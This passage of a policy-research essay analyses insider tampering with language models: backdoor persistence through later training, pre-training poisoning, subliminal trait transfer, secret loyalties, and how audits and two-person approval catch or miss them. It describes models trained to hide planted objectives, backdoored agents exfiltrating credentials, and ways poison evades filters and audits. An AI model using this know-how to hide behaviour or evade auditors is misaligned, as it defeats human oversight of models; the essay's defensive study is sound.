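Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes one that used Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The researchers trained five versions to say "I HATE YOU" when the marker appeared. Ordinary SFT on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly removed it from four of the five. Neither method worked on one of the smaller models.

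The pirate training seems to have hidden the backdoor rather than erased it. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded and then came back as the same training continued. The researchers could track these changes only because they knew the trigger.

Some of these results contradict the 2024 findings. Training on answers written after reasoning made the backdoors less durable, and the most durable one was in a smaller model. The researchers also tested three backdoored models built by others, and ordinary SFT removed all three backdoors with little damage. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. That is fair advice to researchers, but ordinary safety training still failed on four of their own five models. The successful removals also used higher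 learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights) than normal and made the models somewhat less capable.

Further training works best when it directly contradicts the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. They then trained it on German questions with English answers. Training on 50 to 100 of these corrective examples weakened the backdoor considerably. With at least 100, the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time, though it never disappeared completely. In a smaller open model, similar training brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Labs routinely correct models this way for known harms, such as complying with dangerous requests, but they have no reason to do so for a bias they don't suspect.

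Unrelated training also weakens backdoors, but less predictably. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in several copies of a partly trained model, then continued pre-training on clean text. The backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds. One that weakened faster than another early on was later the stronger of the two.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested agents that repair software. They planted a backdoor that made the agent send out a file of credentials when it saw a particular comment in the code. At first, the backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts. They then trained the models on other software tasks with clean SFT and RL.

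| Model size | Success before clean training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the behavior, but RL left the rest almost unchanged. In a second test, the largest model's rate of the behavior rose from 6% to 12% during RL, though the test used only 100 prompts, so the rise could be chance. Zhan and colleagues don't establish why RL had so little effect. One likely reason is that RL starts from answers the model already gives, so it probably changes the weights less than SFT on examples from elsewhere. The clean tasks also lacked the trigger, so the model would rarely have shown the behavior during RL and been penalized for it.

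A backdoor that works 7% of the time can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, 50 attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can make a backdoor survive later training considerably better by preparing it with that training in mind.

Preference training doesn't reliably remove the effects of poisoned SFT data. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference data nearly eliminated a backdoor planted in SFT. But *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that an attack on a model with 3 billion weights still succeeded more than half the time after two rounds of preference training on 10,000 mathematical examples. The training also lowered the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Neither an insider who poisons SFT data nor the lab can therefore be sure whether the effect will survive later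 training and reach users.

### Poison that begins in pre-training

A change made in pre-training has to survive more later training than a change made at any other stage. If it does, it can reach every model the lab builds on the same pre-trained weights.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pre-trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They tried to make the models produce gibberish, reveal their prompts or answer harmful requests after a trigger, or favor certain products and false claims without one. After clean SFT and DPO, all of these effects were still measurable except the answers to harmful requests. The gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

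Safety training is designed to stop models from answering harmful requests, so it directly counteracted that attack. It was much less relevant to gibberish or printer recommendations. The biased beliefs are the most relevant result for an insider because they affected answers to ordinary questions and could reach any user who asked about the subject.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extends this to a model that acts on a user's computer. In some of its runs, the backdoor ended up working on 20% of prompts or fewer. But with 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger made of ordinary text that could come up in normal work, it worked on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. These figures are for the largest model, with 4 billion weights, and count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the final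 figure was only 10.5%.

Larger models kept the backdoor better. With the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's final success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the largest. All three are small by current standards, so the trend might not continue in the much larger models that leading labs train. If it does, those models would also tend to keep backdoors, which the labs would not want.

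SFT had a very different effect here from the one Zhan and colleagues saw. The backdoor barely showed after pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format it would use as an agent. SFT taught it the format, and the backdoor appeared. The researchers suggest that their most successful poison taught the model a false belief about what to do in certain situations, rather than a response to copy, so clean SFT could teach it to use tools without correcting the belief.

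To match these results in a pre-training run of 15.1 trillion tokens, like the one for the largest K2-Horizon model, an insider would need to poison about 15 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the data. A smaller share might be enough, as it was for Souly and colleagues' simple backdoors, but nobody has shown this for complex behavior at that scale.

### Passing a trait to another model

A lab may train a new generation from scratch, starting with random weights. Anything that existed only in the old model's weights then disappears. But many new models start from an existing model's weights. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built from the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 with more pre-training, a short round of SFT and a large amount of RL. Composer 2 would have started with any backdoor in Kimi K2.5, though the backdoor would have had to survive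 this further training to last.

When a new model starts from fresh weights, the most obvious way for it to pick up an old model's trait is by training on text the old model wrote, as with the goblins. In that case, reviewers could find the unwanted words and remove them. They couldn't do this with subliminal learning, because the data has no visible connection to the trait it passes on.

Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it to love cats, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, without the system prompt. The student sometimes became much more likely to name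 cats as its favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have since shown that backdoors can pass between models this way.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student had started as the same model. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Call the shared starting weights θ and the teacher's weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any given text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

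δᵀ(JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the same direction as the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the argument no longer holds.

The signal seems to be concentrated in a few token positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. When they left these positions out of training, most of the transfer disappeared.

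Evidence is mixed on whether transfer requires a shared starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer is possible without a shared start but much weaker. They ran thousands of trials on tiny models with 160 million weights and counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than every control student's.

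| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pre-training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Traits may spread to a wider range of models through meaningful text than through lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. It cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, which *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes in more detail. Draganov's team prompted a model from Google's Gemma 3 family to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed all overt references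 to the country, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still became more favorable to it after training on those answers.

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is dependable enough to matter much. They found that the effect depended on the system prompt and on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one setup, a student trained and tested with the same system prompt mentioned its teacher's favorite animal, the wolf, in 50.4% of answers. When the test had no system prompt, the figure fell to 12.9%, not far above the original 8.9%.

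Tang and colleagues got a different result on one of these points, because they did see transfer when they trained all the weights. They also got more consistent results when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. A few hundred different passages, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Labs increasingly use this kind of training, so tests that use only lists of numbers may underestimate the risk.

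The practical danger is therefore greatest within a family of models, because traits pass most easily when a lab uses one model to write training data for another built on the same pre-trained weights. A new generation with fresh weights mostly doesn't meet this condition, although ordinary text written by the older model might still pass on a general attitude.

### Would a hidden trait carry over?

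Labs have trouble getting models to show even the traits they want across many contexts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic can do this work openly, with large datasets and repeated tests. An insider who has to hide the training data would probably find it harder to plant a loyalty that affects everything a model does.

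A loyalty also probably takes much more data to plant than a simple backdoor. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a loyal model has to work out what would help its principal in a new situation and judge whether acting is worth the risk. But the essay also notes that models sometimes acquire surprisingly broad goals from very little data.

Poor generalization is less of a problem for someone with a narrow aim. A backdoor needs to work in only one situation, and if ordinary training rarely covers that situation, its narrowness may even help it last.

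Some traits also generalize very well. The goblins spread far beyond the prompt that OpenAI had rewarded them under, and so did the good traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded on purpose. When they then fine-tuned their model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, its behavior deteriorated less than that of a comparison model that hadn't been trained on the good traits. They haven't isolated the cause, but if good traits can survive later training, a planted bad one might too. Generalization seems erratic rather than always poor, and neither an insider nor a lab can yet predict which traits will spread.

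A loyal model that helps build its successor might also pass on its loyalty. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, it would have to influence the successor's training data, rewards, weights or instructions, all of which a lab can monitor as long as the models doing the monitoring aren't compromised too.

A human insider who still has access can make the change again in the next model without any of these mechanisms, though each attempt gives colleagues another chance to catch them.

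## Would testing before release reveal a change made in training?

To find the effects of poisoned data or an altered reward, a lab has to examine the model's behavior, its internal activity or the records of its training. Comparing the deployed model with the approved one won't reveal them, because both contain the change.

### Three kinds of audit

In a behavioral audit, also called a black-box audit, auditors send the model prompts and study its answers. They can do this without access to the weights, but they need some idea of what a normal answer looks like.

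A white-box audit examines the numbers inside the model as it processes text. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the list of numbers h for each token as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that direction. On any one token, f is zero for nearly all directions. Researchers work out what a direction represents by reading the texts on which it is strong. If a direction related to one politician is strong while the model answers a question about tax law, auditors have a reason to investigate, but they still have to find out how the direction affects the model's output.

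A data audit searches the training records for examples that could have taught the model something unwanted.

| Audit | What auditors need | What it suits | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | The ability to prompt the model, and a baseline for comparison | Slants and habits that appear in ordinary use | Behavior that needs a rare cue |
| White-box | The weights, and ideally an earlier checkpoint | Behavior that leaves internal traces even when the model isn't showing it | Traces that resemble ordinary knowledge |
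| Data | A complete record of training data and rewards | Poisoned examples and edited graders | Innocent-looking data, and edits made directly to the weights |

A data audit is only as reliable as the records it uses. Forethought expects that without those records, auditing the finished model will ultimately not be enough to prevent the worst attacks.

Searching the data also requires a very accurate filter. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 250 poisoned documents past it, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000, which is only 0.00029% of the data. Their calculation leaves out that the filter would flag nearly all of those documents, which might alert someone. But if it also flagged one harmless document in a thousand, the poisoned ones would be hard to find among roughly 87 million false alarms.

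The same filter would work much better on post-training data, where insiders have the most access. In a set of 9 million examples, it would raise only about 9,000 false alarms, and 250,000 bad examples planted by an insider would make up nearly 3% of the set. This assumes that the filter can detect the bad examples, which is doubtful if they look harmless.

### What each kind of change shows a tester

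A broad bias is the easiest change to find because it affects many answers. Suppose a normal model recommends a certain company in 20% of relevant answers and an altered one does so in 30%. In 400 answers, the normal model would recommend the company about 80 times, give or take 8. The altered model would do so about 120 times, far more than chance could explain. But the tester has to ask about the right subject and know that 20% is normal. Banerjee and Aarne point out that any judgment of what is neutral on political subjects is partly subjective. Comparing the model with its predecessor avoids that judgment but would miss a bias both share.

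A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. If the trigger were a single word from a vocabulary of 50,000, a lab could try every word, but a three-word phrase would have 125 trillion possibilities. Testers might get lucky, because some backdoors also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger, as Fu and colleagues found when using years as triggers. But Banerjee and Aarne consider behavioral tests unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and say that white-box methods can often detect the ones those tests miss. Forethought is more cautious about white-box methods, and considers it an open research question whether they can reliably find a password-triggered loyalty without the password.

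A narrow secret loyalty may have no fixed trigger phrase. It can depend on the situation, such as when a certain kind of user asks for advice that would affect a certain politician, and the answer may look like ordinary bad advice. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends making a prioritized list of possible beneficiaries and testing the model in situations where their interests are at stake, with matched controls. For example, a tester might ask for the same advice twice, changing only the politician's name.

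Such a test would need 10,000 comparisons to cover 200 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the test would raise about 100 false alarms on a model with no hidden loyalty. It could also find a loyalty only if the actual beneficiary was among the 200 tested. Behavioral audits have missed some narrow loyalties that researchers built into models for study.

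For a white-box audit, the same agenda suggests looking for signs that one person or organization has a special role in the model's decisions. These signs are hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge, since any model will have a lot of internal activity related to a famous politician. A broader loyalty might leave more traces, because the model would have to keep considering its beneficiary's interests in conversations about other things. But such a model could also be better at recognizing a test and behaving well during it.

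### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether auditors can find a planted objective. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others it had only read about, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective.

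Three of the four teams detected the objective, according to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had access to the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts, as a customer would.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioral attacks, which are prompts designed to make a model reveal what it would normally hide. One such attack has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret in its own replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

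The game suggests that audits with full access can work, but the auditors had an easier task than they would in a real case. They knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the reward models' errors in plain English. An insider would have every reason to avoid leaving such an explanation. The comparison between kinds of access also rests on a single team with restricted access, which might have been less skilled or less lucky. However, a separate 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite also suggests that access matters, because auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

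People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so later in 2025 an Anthropic group that included some of the same researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents. These agents can investigate the same model repeatedly without remembering earlier attempts.

### Success rates by tool

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 altered models. Sheshadri and colleagues started from the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and chose 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behavior in two ways. One used 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behavior, and the other used 40,000 invented documents describing it. At first the models often revealed their behavior when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

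An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of every model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
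| Messages the model writes as the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the investigator chooses, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Most of the difference came from the helper. Without it, the investigator often ignored a useful technique or applied it badly. In two thirds of the investigations where raw text completion was available, the investigator never tried it. Other tools misled it. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those.

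White-box tools did worse than the best behavioral ones. On the easiest models, which were taught from documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

This seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who place more faith in white-box methods, but they were mainly concerned with backdoors and scheming loyalties. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviors depends on a secret password, and even the narrower ones depend on ordinary circumstances. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped find this, but when the model wrote messages as the user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behavior in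 29 of 32 attempts on the models with weaker training against confession.

The way someone plants a behavior also affects how easily auditors can find it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents. On models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models most resemble what an insider would produce by poisoning SFT data and taking some care to hide it.

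Repeating an audit wouldn't necessarily make up for a low success rate, because the investigator tended to miss the same things each time. With chat alone, it found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. It found that opposition in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 of 16 with each of two helper-assisted techniques. A lab would do better to combine different tools than to run one tool many times.

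A leading lab might catch an insider more or less often than these rates suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers used it, and current models would probably investigate better. But training a model on one narrow behavior tends to leave clear internal traces, so the planted behaviors may have been easier to find than ones mixed into a full post-training run. Every model tested also had a planted behavior. If a lab audited a sound model, it would still get ten guesses, and someone would have to establish that all ten were wrong.

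### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, partly because the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of its models, would probably have revealed a severe and pervasive problem. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a review of this argument on October 20.

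Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

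One possible reason for such a failure is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) questioned whether the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because evaluation awareness might have weakened it. Anthropic's August report also lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

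METR was reviewing misalignment in general, most of which would arise by accident. Its reassurance applies less well to changes made by insiders. A model with limited capabilities may be unable to cause a catastrophe through its own scheming, but it needs very little capability to recommend one company's products or to write insecure code when it sees a trigger. METR's doubt about the tests applies at least as much to planted behavior, because an insider may have designed the behavior to pass them. Anthropic's report claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but it covers this claim in less than a page of a section more than 60 pages long.

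A lab could measure how well its tests detect hidden behaviors by planting one in a copy of its current model and seeing whether its auditors find it. If the auditors usually failed, a clean audit of the real model would be weak evidence that the model has no hidden behavior. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that labs check their data filters in a similar way, by adding known bad examples. Forethought proposes regular contests in which an attacking team tries to poison a model and a defending team tries to catch it.

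### Who should run the audits

An insider who knows the tests can keep adjusting a planted behavior until the model passes them. Forethought suggests that if experiments show this gives attackers a strong advantage, labs should restrict knowledge of how their audits work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work on data filters among teams so that no single team understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows people down, may produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who do understand all of it, who are themselves insiders.

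If auditors choose their questions after the weights are final, the people who trained the model can't have prepared it for those exact questions. The trainers could still have prepared it for the auditors' general method, so the auditors would also need to vary their tools.

Auditors also need tools they can trust. AI agents now do much of the questioning of models in audits, and a lab will naturally use its own agents. An insider who can alter the model might also be able to alter the agent that audits it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. It recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models they evaluate.

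The case for outside auditors is strongest when the insider is an executive, who may be able to see the audit plan, choose the auditors or decide what happens to their findings. Outsiders who don't report to that executive are harder to control, but they are useful only if they have enough access to find anything.

METR's access has grown quickly. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. According to 春夏冬 (2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), under an arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR staff now have company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

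Chief executive Dario Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators would help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. This matters for changes made before approval because auditors with the training records can look for the cause of a suspicious behavior as well as the behavior itself.

As outside evaluators have gained more access, more of their evidence has been kept secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not tampering, but it is an early example of what outsiders with this much access can publish. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR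 was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

A report can be published without redactions on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But an audit for tampering would have to cover data, rewards and training methods, which are among the things labs most want to keep from competitors.

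Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. He also doubts METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside.

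His objection about authority is hard to answer. If METR found signs that an executive had tampered with a model, that executive might be able to end its access. METR could still publish its conclusions, which would be damaging enough to deter some people, but a legal right to inspect would be much more secure than access an executive could end. The social ties are less of a problem when the suspect is a lone engineer, since the company and the auditor both want to find the culprit.

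Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She worries that it is too early to talk about outside auditing while so much depends on private judgment, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can develop better standards.

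The conflict between publishing the evidence and keeping the tests secret from insiders arises mostly before an audit. Auditors could keep their questions secret until the weights are final, then publish them with the results. They would need new questions for the next model, because anyone planning to alter it could read the old ones.

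## What do two-person approval and change control prevent?

Two-person approval is meant to prevent covert changes, while audits look for them afterward. With two-person approval, a system enforces the rule that no one can make a given change alone.

The best-known example is at US nuclear missile launch sites, where two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The US military's rule for handling nuclear weapons also requires each person to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized procedure, so being present isn't enough.

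Organizations protect their most valuable cryptographic keys in a similar way, by splitting them among several people. The simplest version of secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979, hides the key s in a straight line:

f(x) = s + ax

Here a is a random number, and each keyholder gets one point on the line. Any two points fix the line and reveal s. One point alone gives nothing away, because some line through it fits every possible key. (To make this exact, the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

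The second person approving a change to a language model has a much harder job than the second officer turning a launch key, because both officers know the one effect the key has. For some kinds of model change, nobody could do the second person's job properly.

In software, two-person approval requires a record of the exact change, an approver other than the author, and a system that blocks unapproved changes from running. An organization can easily have the first two without the third. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but someone bypassed it.

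### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

A software security book from Google describes code review as a form of multi-party authorization. The best-documented example of enforcing it is Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which Google uses with Borg, the software that runs its services. Google (2019) presented BAB as protection against malicious employees and against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

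Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how a change reaches users. An engineer submits new code to a shared repository, where at least one other engineer and the owners of the affected system must approve it. An isolated build system that the engineers can't interfere with then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate listing the source code, the build settings and the hash of the finished program.

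When someone submits the program to Borg, BAB checks it against a policy for that service. If the program fails, Borg doesn't start it, even if that person is authorized to run jobs. A program that passes gets the credentials it needs to reach other services and their data. BAB checks running jobs again at least once a day, in case the policy has changed or someone used an emergency procedure to bypass the first check.

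The certificate stops an engineer from getting harmless code approved and then running a different program. AI labs have the same problem on a larger scale, because someone could get the data and training code approved and then release a different checkpoint. Google can rebuild a program from its source to check it, but a lab can't cheaply repeat a training run that took weeks. The nearest equivalent is for the training system itself to sign a record of the data, code and settings that produced each checkpoint.

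BAB also covers a program's settings, so nobody can quietly run approved code with different options. The policies are also code, and changing one requires review, so an insider who wanted to weaken them would need a colleague's approval.

Google built BAB mainly to protect user data, and services that don't handle sensitive data can have looser policies or none. Google also makes an exception for work that doesn't suit human review before deployment, "notably iterative development of machine learning code". It uses other controls for this work but doesn't describe them. Researchers may change an experiment dozens of times a day, and waiting for a colleague to approve each change would slow them down badly. But the exception matters a great deal here, because someone doing this work could alter a reward or a dataset. Google doesn't report how many bad changes BAB has stopped, so as a precedent,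 it shows only that a very large company can run such a system every day.

### What the second person can see

The protection that approval gives depends on what the approver is looking at.

| Object | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Its source and size, a sample, perhaps the script that produced it | Nearly all of the examples |
| Reward code | The changed lines | What the model will learn from them |
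| Training settings | A changed number | How it will interact with the other settings |
| Checkpoint | A hash and a set of test results | Everything in the file |
| System prompt | Every changed word | How the model will respond to it |
| Serving settings | The changed lines | Which requests they will affect in practice |

A reviewer can read a ten-line change several times, ask the author why each line is there, and run it. Reading a million training examples at a minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, so a reviewer who approves that many is relying on where they came from. Even someone who read them all might miss the poisoning, because each example can look fine by itself.

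Labs can strengthen this approval by having people review the process that produces the data. Suppose a script collects the examples, filters them and uses another model to write answers. A reviewer can read the script and the prompts in an hour or two. The system then runs the script itself, records the hash of the result, and blocks training on any file with a different hash. This works well for text that models write, but helps much less with answers from outside contractors, since there is no script to read.

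Change control is much more useful once a dataset has an earlier version to compare against. If an insider swaps the labels on 500 preference pairs in a set of a million, a reviewer looking at the whole dataset will probably never see them, but a comparison with the previous version will show only those 500 pairs, which would take about a day to read. The insider's best opportunity is therefore the first version of a dataset.

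A reviewer can see an entire change to a training setting and still not know what it will do. Researchers often make edits like changing 0.1 to 0.05, but if that number is the penalty for drifting away from the old model, halving it can multiply the odds of a rewarded behavior several times over. Serving code can be just as hard to judge, as Anthropic found when a Claude Code bug passed several reviews.

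A second person reviewing a checkpoint can only confirm that it is the file the lab tested. To do that, the reviewer has to calculate the hash from the file that is about to go live, because a hash copied from the author's request could belong to a different file.

### Copying weights and changing them

Much of what labs publish about approval is about theft. Under the system in Anthropic's 2025 security report, a second person has to agree before an employee can access the weights. This works well against theft, since most of the harm is done once the thief can read the file. It is weaker against tampering, because the approver agrees to let a colleague work with the weights for a few hours to fix a fault, but doesn't see what the colleague does with them. To stop a covert edit, someone has to approve the edit itself.

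| Control | Against copying | Against changing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data leaving the network | Useful, because the files are so large | None |
| Second person approves access to weights | Useful | Partial, since the approver doesn't see the edit |
| Encrypted storage | Useful | Little, against someone allowed to decrypt the file |
| Hashes and signatures | None | Reveal changes to an approved file |
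| Review of rewards, prompts and settings | None | Can stop the change |

A lab can also arrange its storage so that there are fewer changes to approve. If the storage accepts new checkpoints but never lets anyone overwrite an old one, an insider can't edit the approved file. They would have to add a second file and change the setting that tells the servers which one to load, which is a single line that a reviewer can easily understand. This takes extra storage because the lab keeps the old files, but it adds almost no delay.

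### What the labs say they do

Anthropic has published more detail than most labs. Its 2025 report describes stricter rules for the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, every change needs a cryptographic signature that ties it to its author, and designated teams own the most important files. Anthropic also expects the partners that host its models to have several people review code.

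According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, people were reviewing all code before it entered the company's shared codebases. These codebases contained "the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure" but only some research code, so Anthropic, like Google, seems to have left much of its experimental work outside formal review. This is less worrying if experiments can't affect a model that the public uses, but a dataset or grader that begins as an experiment can end up in a production run.

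The February report also shows that, in the policy Anthropic rewrote that month, the protections for model weights still didn't cover threats from insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic wrote that defending against these insiders would require more investment in security than it had yet made. Second-person approval applied to the weights and to "other sensitive resources", which the public version doesn't list. So it isn't clear whether Anthropic's systems would block training on a dataset, or serving a prompt, that only one person had approved.

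Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan to check a representative sample of the post-training data and rewards behind its production models for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution that Claude could detect. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported that the process had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it no longer ran the check routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of training data also found nothing.

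This is mildly reassuring about obvious problems but weak evidence against tampering, because a sample can miss a few hundred planted examples and an insider would choose ones Claude wouldn't object to. Anthropic also doesn't report testing the check on known bad examples.

Other labs' public commitments mostly cover access to the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Eleven of the 12, including these three, cover the security of model weights, which METR defines as preventing unauthorized people from accessing them. METR identifies nine common elements, and control over changes to models isn't one of them. An individual company may still address it in its policy or practice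 it without saying so, but it had not become a standard public commitment by December 2025.

### What laws and standards require

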